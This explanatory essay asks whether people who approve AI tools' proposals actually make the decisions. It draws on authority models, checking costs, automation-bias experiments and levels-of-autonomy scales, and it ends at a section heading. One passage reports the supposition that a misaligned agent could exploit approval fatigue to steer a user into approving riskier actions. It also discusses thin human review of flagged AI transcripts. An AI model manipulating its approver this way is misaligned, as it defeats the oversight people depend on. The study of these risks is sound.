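# Whether the Human Operating a Powerful AI Tool Remains the Effective Decision-Maker

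## Formal and real authority over a decision

People who use AI tools usually have final approval. The tool proposes a diagnosis, a loan decision, or a code change, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Long before these tools existed, economists studying company boards and engineers studying chemical plant operators asked whether the person in that position really determines the outcome, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

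An office manager's firm uses an AI tool to prepare its tax return. The tool produces a forty-page document for her to approve. She has the right to refuse, but she can't follow the depreciation schedules, the deadline is this afternoon, and last year's return went through without trouble, so she approves it. The firm's records will correctly show that she approved the return, but she would have approved a quite different one just as readily.

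This matters for AI safety because one popular argument is that AI is safe so long as it comes as tools that people steer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls such tools "mech suits". The argument depends on the person making the decisions. If she only signs off on what the tool recommends, she does not stop its mistakes, or any bad aims it picked up in training, from affecting the decision.

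### The boss who does not know

The standard terms come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and whoever has it is the effective decision-maker. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose. Ratification, a more neutral term for rubber-stamping, means approving a proposal without independently judging its merits, as an office manager might do with a tax return.

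Aghion and Tirole explain the gap between formal and real authority by who knows what. In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several projects that look alike at the outset. At least one is bad enough that neither would want to choose without knowing more. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The same project is best for both with probability *a*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence.

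The principal holds formal authority. If she is informed, which happens with probability *E*, she picks her favourite option whatever the agent proposes. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, which he is with probability *e*, she accepts his proposal, because it is also her favourite with probability *a* and a guess of her own could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's real authority is the probability that his choice prevails, (1 − *E*)*e*.

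For software, congruence can mean the chance that the tool proposes what the person would have chosen if she had understood the options. This definition doesn't require the software to want anything.

The principal's effort to inform herself depends on how much she can already expect from the agent. If her favourite project is worth *B* to her, she can expect *aeB* even if she stays ignorant, where *a* is the congruence between her interests and the agent's and *e* is the probability that the agent is informed. Finding out for herself therefore gains her only (1 − *ae*)*B*, and she increases her effort until a little more would cost more than it gained. If *B* is 1 and the cost of effort is *E*²/2, she chooses *E* = 1 − *ae*. With congruence fixed at 0.9, her effort falls as the agent improves.

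| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and decides (*E*) | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Agent's proposal goes through, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| No project goes ahead | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Principal's expected payoff, net of effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The principal has the same rights and stakes in both columns, and looking takes her the same effort. Her adviser got better, so looking became less worthwhile and control of the outcome moved to him. She is also much better off (with no adviser, she would get 0.5). Ratifying good advice is sensible here, so urging people to take their approvals more seriously may not do much.

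The example takes *e* as given, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the agent chooses how hard to work. He works less when he expects the boss to overrule him, and may do better if she gives him the formal right to decide. This part of the theory matters less for a tool whose competence its developers have largely settled in training.

The good result depends on *a* staying high. Suppose it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, perhaps because a new version of the tool behaves differently or because the firm has started feeding it a kind of case it handles badly. If the principal knew this, she would raise *E* from 0.145 to about 0.72 and get a payoff of 0.54. Without that knowledge she keeps *E* at 0.145 and gets 0.38, which is worse than having no adviser, as is true whenever *a* is below 0.45 and she leaves *E* unchanged. She would discover the drop in congruence mainly by looking into the proposals herself,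 which she now does about one time in seven.

The basic model also restricts the payoffs. An uninformed principal always ratifies because the agent's choice never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Suppose instead that an uncongruent proposal causes her a loss *L* times the benefit of a congruent one. Blind acceptance is then worthwhile only if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*)*L*, so at *a* = 0.9 the loss must be less than nine times the benefit. Many decisions fail that test. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal facing harmful projects can still use her formal authority by withholding approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules the harmful ones out. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify at no cost. Soft information, which she cannot verify, is just a suggestion, and an AI tool's fluent explanation is often soft in this sense.

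Two further results bear on AI directly. First, if the principal supervises *m* agents and the burden on her depends on her total effort, *E* in the worked example becomes (1 − *ae*)/*m*. With ten good advisers, she is informed about each proposal 1.5% of the time, and each adviser gets his way in 94% of cases. Actual supervision can be spread far more thinly. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect reviewers in this position either to rubber-stamp or to pass the reviewing on to more AI. Second, if the principal can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, and each day of delay reduces profit, she checks less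 thoroughly the sooner the opportunity will expire. If she trusts the agent enough, she skips the check.

A tool can also gain real authority before anyone is asked to approve anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI in management decisions, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them. Managers may keep the power to approve decisions and still choose only among the options the system presents.

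### The price of checking

A second family of models deals with plain error, the main reason an AI tool's proposals go wrong. The simplest is in *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026). A worker receives a draft that contains a defect with probability *q*. The longer she searches, the more likely she is to find any defect, with diminishing returns. If she misses one, someone must spend time cleaning up later. Lijo's illustrative numbers are an average of five minutes to find a defect that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to clean up if she misses it.

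On those numbers checking is worth the trouble only if the tool errs more than about 0.85% of the time. The more surprising part is what happens above that threshold. At an error rate of 10%, the best policy is to check for about twelve minutes; at 1%, for less than one. In both cases the share of defective drafts that get past her is the same 0.85%. The better tool makes her work "faster, not cleaner", because she takes the whole improvement as saved time. (Lijo shows that this exact constancy depends on the assumed shape of the search, and with other shapes the escape rate drifts somewhat.)

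Trusting the tool too much does more harm than trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of what it is appears to save about twelve minutes a task, but the loss is more than thirty minutes once the extra defects are counted. If she believes the rate is ten times what it is, she loses about seven minutes. Measuring the error rate also takes work. To be 95% sure that a tool is good enough to leave unchecked, at the stakes above, she would need 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. It passed none when given the true rate. This is evidence about AI reviewers and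 only weakly suggests how people would behave.

All of this assumes that the person checking cares about the total burden of errors and effort, but often she bears only part of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker and an employer with different stakes in the same task. In its illustrative setting, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the employer. If doing the job by hand would take her 2.5 units of effort, giving it to the AI unchecked saves her that effort and loses her 1.4 units in expected success. The employer loses 2.6 and recovers only 0.75, since it bears only part of the burden of her effort. If she is poor at spotting the AI's errors, checking isn't worth her while either, so she can reasonably hand the task to a tool that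 is worse at it than she is. Huang and colleagues find that a more capable AI can widen the range of weak checkers who do this, and that overestimating the AI widens it further.

Employers cannot easily get people to check an AI's answers by paying them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays people only for the accuracy of what they submit, the cost of getting them to do any checking grows without limit as the AI improves. When the tool is nearly always right, a person who submits its answer untouched earns nearly the full reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which people accept the AI's answer even though they know they would be somewhat more accurate themselves, because the gain is too small to justify the effort of working the problem out.

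Psychologists usually describe the same behaviour as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool misses even when other evidence reveals it. Bias and rational ratification can look identical from outside, and researchers can't tell them apart by counting how often people overrule a tool or catch its errors. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A biased reviewer might improve with training or a warning, whereas a reviewer who has correctly concluded that checking isn't worth the effort needs easier checks or higher stakes. In practice the two overlap, because a person who rationally stops checking a reliable system, and suffers nothing for it, gradually forms a habit that persists when the system stops being reliable. Psychologists call this learned carelessness.

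### Bainbridge's irony

The models above treat the effort needed to become informed as fixed, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already given reasons to think it rises. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where designers automated the work because they thought the human operator unreliable, then left the operator whatever they could not automate. That usually included watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

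She pointed out that skills fade without use, and that people learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. The first generation of monitors, who used to do the job by hand, may cope on what they remember, but their successors will lack that experience. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

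Bainbridge's more serious irony is that the firm installed the control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than he can, he cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge in a general way whether they seem acceptable, and if the firm brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Her partial remedy was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

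In the Aghion–Tirole example, if disuse makes finding out twice as hard, the principal with the good adviser is informed about 7% of the time instead of 14.5%, and so gets even less practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal with limited human input, set off this kind of decline in the people who supervise them. Some of their evidence comes from developers' own reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Industrial psychologists have known about this mechanism for forty years.

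### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test for whether a given approver is in a position to decide anything. They start from the idea that human oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to do that. On their account, oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

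- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't wired to anything fails this condition, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation to tell that something is wrong and what to do about it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
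- Self-control: she can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job dull enough that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for. An overseer with a conflicting interest fails here, as when a manager must both guard against unfair hiring and deliver the highest-scoring candidates.

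The office manager does well on three of the four conditions. Her refusal would stop the return from going out, she is sober and awake, and she wants the return to be correct. But she lacks epistemic access, and in her case that is enough to make the other three ineffective. Epistemic access corresponds to *E* in the Aghion–Tirole model, except that the principal in that model is either fully informed or ignorant, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with different contexts requiring different amounts of it. The model also assumes that the other three conditions are met, since its principal can always reverse the agent, never gets tired, and pursues her own interest perfectly.

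A lack of time alone can deprive subject experts of epistemic access. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 AI-graded student answers, a sample solution and twenty minutes to find the errors, which is less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

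Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, someone who has no means of judging what she signs is not responsible for the errors she lets through, even though her signature is meant partly to show who is responsible. One could reply that she is responsible for agreeing to sign without those means. That seems right if she could have declined the role, but much less so if it came with the job.

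### Gates, switches and the size of what people approve

Laws and company policies rarely require all four conditions. They tend to require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can stop, what a system does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think this phrase covers two different arrangements. They reserve it for processes that produce no output without the person's contribution. If the process runs by default and the person can intervene to change or halt it, they call the arrangement human on the loop. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop, they write, "however routine" it becomes. The office manager is therefore fully in the loop, but that establishes only that she has causal power. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for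 further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

Whether she can do any of that depends heavily on how much work she has to judge at once. This amount is the unit of delegation, the work a tool does between two points at which a person can judge it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first AI products to spread widely produced output that a person could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short bursts of code. Agents that work for hours produce much larger units, and Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of producing such work to keep falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because human time limits verification.

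Making the units small again creates another problem. When an agent asks permission at every step, the result is what Mitchell and colleagues describe as approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking but stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Had the tax tool asked the office manager to confirm each of several hundred entries, she would probably have been clicking without reading by the third page.

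## Scales that rank how much a machine decides

Rules that require a human in the loop sort systems into two groups, those that wait for a person and those that don't. Since the 1970s, engineers have made finer distinctions with scales that rank systems by level of automation, meaning how a person and a machine divide the work of deciding and acting. A good enough scale might show where a tool becomes a system that acts on its own. The office manager could then look up her tax tool's level to learn whether she was still making the decision.

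### A scale for undersea robots

Engineers usually credit Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) with the idea of ranking how much a machine decides. Teleoperators are remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms. Undersea work was pushing divers to the limits of safety, and the remote machines that might replace them were clumsy and gave operators a poor view in murky water. Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so they proposed supervisory control, in which a person hands over parts of a job, watches the machine do them, and steps in when necessary. In one system from their laboratory at MIT, an operator could program an arm to grip a nut, give it half a turn, pull, and repeat until the nut came off. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick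 or pressing a stop button.

Their ten levels cover the ways they saw to divide a task between such a machine and its operator. Most later authors use a shortened version of the list, roughly as follows. The right-hand column adds what the person can do before anything happens.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and do everything |
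| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Pick any of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Pick one of the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Refuse, or not answer |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Veto it in time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then tells the person | Nothing |
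| 8 | Carries it out, and tells the person only if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Carries it out, and tells the person only if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The middle of the scale matters most for who decides. At level 4 the computer only suggests an action, and the person has to do the rest. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes, and at level 7 it acts and then tells the person. If the operator is asleep, the computer can still act at level 6 but not at level 5. Baum and Laux's distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop also falls between these two levels. If the operator approves every suggestion, though, levels 4 to 7 all lead to the same actions, and she has less to do as the level rises.

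The shortened list also dropped some conditions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 table. It ran to three pages and set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. At level 6 of that table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the shortened list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". A restricted time could be too short for the human to read the proposal, let alone think about it.

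The title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The scale does not account for how much work is delegated at a time. An AI agent that asks for approval after every step is at level 5, and the usual reading of the scale gives the same level to an agent that takes five hundred steps and then asks for approval of them all.

### One tool, four levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single rating with four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can rate high on some and low on others.

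The office manager's tax tool is an example. Suppose the firm bought a $40,000 delivery van this year, and the tax rules let it deduct either the whole cost now or $8,000 a year for five years.

| Function | What the tool does | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects every transaction from the bank, and shows her the records if she asks | 8 |
| Analysing it | Classifies the van as equipment and works out the deductions, and shows her the working if she asks | 8 |
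| Choosing | Picks the immediate deduction, and mentions the other method if she asks | 8 |
| Acting | Files the return if she approves | 5 |

A single rating for the tool would probably be 5, because nothing reaches the tax office without her approval, but that rating would describe only the filing. Suppose she knows that a large contract starting in January will raise the tax rate on the firm's profits from 15% to 30%, and the tool has no record of the contract. Deducting the full cost of the van now would save $6,000. Spreading the deduction would save $1,200 this year and $2,400 in each of the next four, or $10,800 in all (ignoring interest).

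The return contains no mistakes, so she could check every figure and still miss the loss. She also has better information than the tool about the one fact that matters. But the tool prompts her only to decide whether to file, after it has already made the choice about the van. Her right to refuse doesn't help her unless she knows there was another method. A single question about which method to use would have given her the decision, and she could have left the other 39 pages alone.

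### Five roles for the person using an AI agent

Newer scales deal with AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers still had no standard definition of the term. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent. The other four are interaction with its environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time.

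*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids part of this problem by classifying the user's role. Its example systems date from June 2025.

| Level and role | How the work is divided | Controls the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does most of the work, and the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
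| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | The user can take over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI's Operator, despite its name |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approval requests, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, a coding agent |
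| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by imagining one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, that receives the same request at each level. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, she decides which reports to read, while the agent suggests searches and writes summaries. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and might tell it to put off the data analysis until she has seen its research questions. When she is an approver, the agent chooses the questions and datasets itself. It asks her for passwords, then whether a casual report in bullet points would be all right. As with the van, she approves the last step after the agent has made the substantive decisions.

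The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple calculation program run unattended all day. Developers therefore can't excuse a highly autonomous product by saying that better models made it inevitable.

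The claim is right about what developers permit, but real authority can't be separated from capability in the same way. In the Aghion–Tirole example, a better-informed adviser gained control even though the boss's rights never changed. An agent could stay at level 4 across several new models while its user's influence shrank with each one.

Their own proposal for measuring autonomy has the same difficulty. In an assisted evaluation, testers first run an agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it completes enough of them, say 90%, it counts as level 5. If not, they let a user give approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on until the agent passes, and they set its level by how much help it needed. If the same product, with the same approval buttons, were tested with a strong model and then a weak one, it could come out at level 5 with the first and level 4 with the second. So the test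 partly measures capability. It also measures how much help the agent needs, which can differ from how much the product involves its user, because a product can ask for many approvals that the agent doesn't need.

Feng and colleagues ask how designers can avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", since users who lose interest approve actions carelessly. A misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might exploit this to gradually lead her to approve riskier actions. They also note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A user can set some conditions in advance, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval whenever it meets a login screen. Outside those conditions, the agent's classification of its own actions determines what she sees. This is close to level 9 on the older scale, where the computer informs the person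 only if it decides to.

Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent as dangerous once it can complete certain tasks by itself, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues judge an agent that stops just before completing such a task and waits for permission to be about as risky, if one simple approval lets it go ahead.

Feng and colleagues would like outside bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. They suggest that a developer could cite a level 3 certificate as evidence that its agent is safe in high-stakes work, because the agent will consult its user before acting. Such a certificate could establish that the agent asks its user, but not that the user can judge what to answer. The user may not even be a person, since they also count an AI system that requests the agent's services as a user.

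People may also not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role when working with agents, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A user who thinks she is a collaborator but has become an approver will not look for the decisions that the agent no longer brings to her.

### The case against levels

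Some people who design and buy automated systems want to stop using levels altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the use of "levels of autonomy". The task force found that the armed services had spent a great deal of time and money on competing definitions. It also found that developers had treated reaching higher levels as the goal, so they had concentrated on what the computer could do by itself and neglected how it would work with its operators. The resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

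The task force also thought that a single rating misdescribes a mission. A drone may follow its planned route automatically while a person decides where to point its camera, so one system can be at several levels at once. This division of work can also change during the flight. Parasuraman and colleagues had already allowed for different levels within one system by rating four functions separately, but those ratings still have to change as the mission goes on.

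The task force thought that the military was using too little autonomy, and that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It reassured commanders that people supervise every system to some degree. That doesn't help much in finding out who decides, because the office manager also supervises her tax tool to some degree.

Johnson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the levels form a ranking at all. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of finding out what they were, it isn't clear who holds the power, even though gathering options seems a lesser job than choosing between them. For instance, a level 3 purchasing tool might cut two hundred suppliers to three and let the buyer choose freely among them. A level 5 tool might propose one supplier and order from it if she approves, with all two hundred and their prices on the screen.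 The level 3 tool ranks lower, but it rules out 197 suppliers that the buyer never sees.

They also separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine at level 6 of 10 might be able to do every part of a task but work only at a person's direction. It would then be fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. Its place on the scale suggests that it is about half autonomous, which is wrong in both senses.

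*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the same distinction between freedom and ability to describe what goes wrong. Giving a machine more freedom than ability is over-trust. Giving it less freedom than its ability allows is under-reliance, as when NASA engineers closely managed early Mars rovers that could have done more by themselves. When a machine has plenty of both, people no longer understand what it is doing, and an approver may have every control she needs without knowing when to use it. Most of the paper's other objections to levels repeat those made in 2011 by several of the same authors, and it relies on the task force's verdict for support, so these are not three independent findings against the scale.

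Experimental evidence is more mixed on whether a system's level of automation predicts how people perform with it. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and concluded that it does. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, noticed that only four of the 18 had used anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators, and listed fifteen correlations between the level of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness of the situation. Twelve were zero. On routine performance of the main task, one study had a perfect positive correlation and another a strong negative one.

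In that comparison, a zero means only that an experiment found no statistically significant difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Five studies can't show that levels make no difference to professionals, but they give very little support for inferring from a system's level how well its professional operators will cope.

Practitioners have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written strict levels into their rules for pilots. Several dropped them after some experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept of levels useful, and nobody did.

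### What defenders say, and what a level records

Jamieson and Skraaning were answering the researcher David Kaber, who accepts that the experiments conflict but wants to keep the levels and refine them. He argues that they are convenient and that designers have no replacement. He also points to the car industry, where the engineering body SAE has adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both take over part of the driving.

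Another defence is that critics blame the scale for how people used it. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The task force partly agreed. It thought the levels gave engineers a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but that people had mistakenly read them as a plan for development. This defence is fair for the 1978 table, which its title confined to a single step, but weaker for the 2000 version, which Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, offered as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated".

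Even as a description, a level covers only how the work is designed to be divided between person and machine. The entries on both scales concern permissions and controls, such as whether the machine may start without approval, whether it must report back, and whether it has an off switch. None of them depends on whether the person knows enough to judge a proposal, and the shortened list dropped the only phrase about giving the person enough time. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and a level mainly describes one of them, causal power.

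The designed level still matters because it limits what someone can do. A person can't veto an action she learns about afterwards, and an observer whose only control is an off switch can't correct one bad choice and keep the rest. Within those limits, a lower level doesn't guarantee more human control. Suppose a shop's ordering tool prepares a hundred orders a week and five are wrong. At level 5, a busy manager approves the whole batch with one click, and all five go out. At level 7, the tool places the orders and then sends a summary. A manager who reads it while there is still time to cancel might catch four. The second manager has more effect on what arrives, even though her tool has more formal freedom.

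Finding out how a person and a machine actually divide decisions requires comparing outcomes. The assisted evaluation of Feng and colleagues comes close because it runs the same tasks with and without a user, but it measures only how often the agent succeeds. Testers could instead give the same proposals to the real approver and to a script that always clicks yes, then count how many results differ. Some of the proposals would need to be bad, because a careful approver would accept every good one, just as the script does. If the bad proposals go through as often with the person as with the script, the person is acting as an observer, even though the scale classes them as an approver.

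## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Comparing a human approver with a script that always clicks yes requires a way to score both. Researchers measure how people respond to machine advice in several ways. The share of recommendations that people accept is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist reviews 1,000 drug doses recommended by an AI tool, of which 50 are wrong. She corrects seven of the wrong doses, replaces ten correct doses with wrong ones, and accepts the other 983.

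| Measure | How to calculate it | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recommendations she rejects or changes ÷ all recommendations | 17 ÷ 1,000 = 1.7% |
| Acceptance rate | 1 − override rate | 98.3% |
| Detection rate | Wrong recommendations she catches ÷ all wrong recommendations | 7 ÷ 50 = 14% |
| Net effect | Accuracy of person and tool together − accuracy of the tool alone | 94.7% − 95.0% = −0.3 points |

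She accepted 43 of the 50 wrong doses, and the script would have done slightly better. Her acceptance rate suggests someone who trusts a good tool and steps in now and then, but very different reviewers could have the same rate.

| Reviewer | Wrong doses in 1,000 | Wrong doses caught | Correct doses overturned | Detection rate | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | 50 | 7 | 10 | 14% | −0.3 |
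| One who overturns only wrong doses | 50 | 17 | 0 | 34% | +1.7 |
| One who overturns only correct doses | 50 | 0 | 17 | 0% | −1.7 |
| A perfect reviewer with a better tool | 17 | 17 | 0 | 100% | +1.7 |

All four accept 98.3% of what they see. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to know which doses were wrong, and it usually can't know that without redoing the work. Experimenters get around this by planting the errors themselves.

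The pharmacist overturns 14% of the wrong doses and about 1% of the correct ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. But correct doses outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so most of her changes are mistakes. Her net effect is *dq* − *f*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the tool's error rate, *d* is her detection rate and *f* is the share of correct doses she overturns. If a new version of the tool makes only five errors in 1,000 and she reviews exactly as before, her net effect falls from −0.3 points to about −1.0, because she has fewer errors to catch and about as many correct doses to overturn.

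A reviewer's net effect measures whether she helps, not how much she decides. If she corrected ten wrong doses and made ten correct ones wrong, her net effect would be zero, but she would have determined twenty outcomes.

### What she would have done alone

Even the detection rate leaves something out. When the pharmacist approves a wrong dose, the tool may have swayed her, or she may have been about to choose the same dose herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by having people decide once, see the advice, and decide again. They then ignore every case where the person and the tool agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. That leaves two ratios:

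- Relative AI reliance = cases where she was wrong at first, the tool was right and she switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong at first and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where she was right at first, the tool was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases where she was right at first and the tool was wrong.

Suppose the pharmacist works out every dose before looking at the tool's. In 120 of the 950 cases where the tool is right, her own dose is wrong, and she switches in 110 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 92%. In 20 of the 50 cases where the tool is wrong, her own dose is right, and she keeps it in seven, so her relative self-reliance is 35%. In the other 30, her own dose is also wrong, so she gave up a correct dose for the tool's in only 13 of the 43 errors that got past her. The script that always clicks yes would score 100% on relative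 AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, (final − initial) / (advice − initial). If the pharmacist would have given 100 mg, the tool recommends 150 mg and she chooses 140 mg, the weight is 40/50, or 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it entirely. The weight doesn't depend on whether 150 mg was a good dose.

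Both methods need a first judgement, which the office manager with the tax return never made. Laboratory researchers usually ask for one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them asked participants for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. Participants in these experiments probably rely on AI more appropriately than most approvers outside the laboratory, who see the answer first. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own.

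### Cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999 in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times. Half of them had a monitoring aid that told them when to act. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did.

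The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%. On another six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong prompt.

On average, participants guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A warning that the tool makes mistakes would therefore have given them no new information. Checking took effort that they needed for the joystick, and they mostly didn't check.

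The students with the aid still scored better, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88, because it failed on twelve events. The students therefore improved on the aid's score by only about 0.7, because they caught some of its errors but made nearly as many new ones. A supervisor deciding whether to give these students the aid should have given it to them, although the experiment is usually cited as a warning about automation.

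Professional pilots have also acted on a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In simulator research of this kind, pilots have also recalled seeing confirming signs that were never on the display. Approvers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked.

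### Doctors with a rigged chatbot

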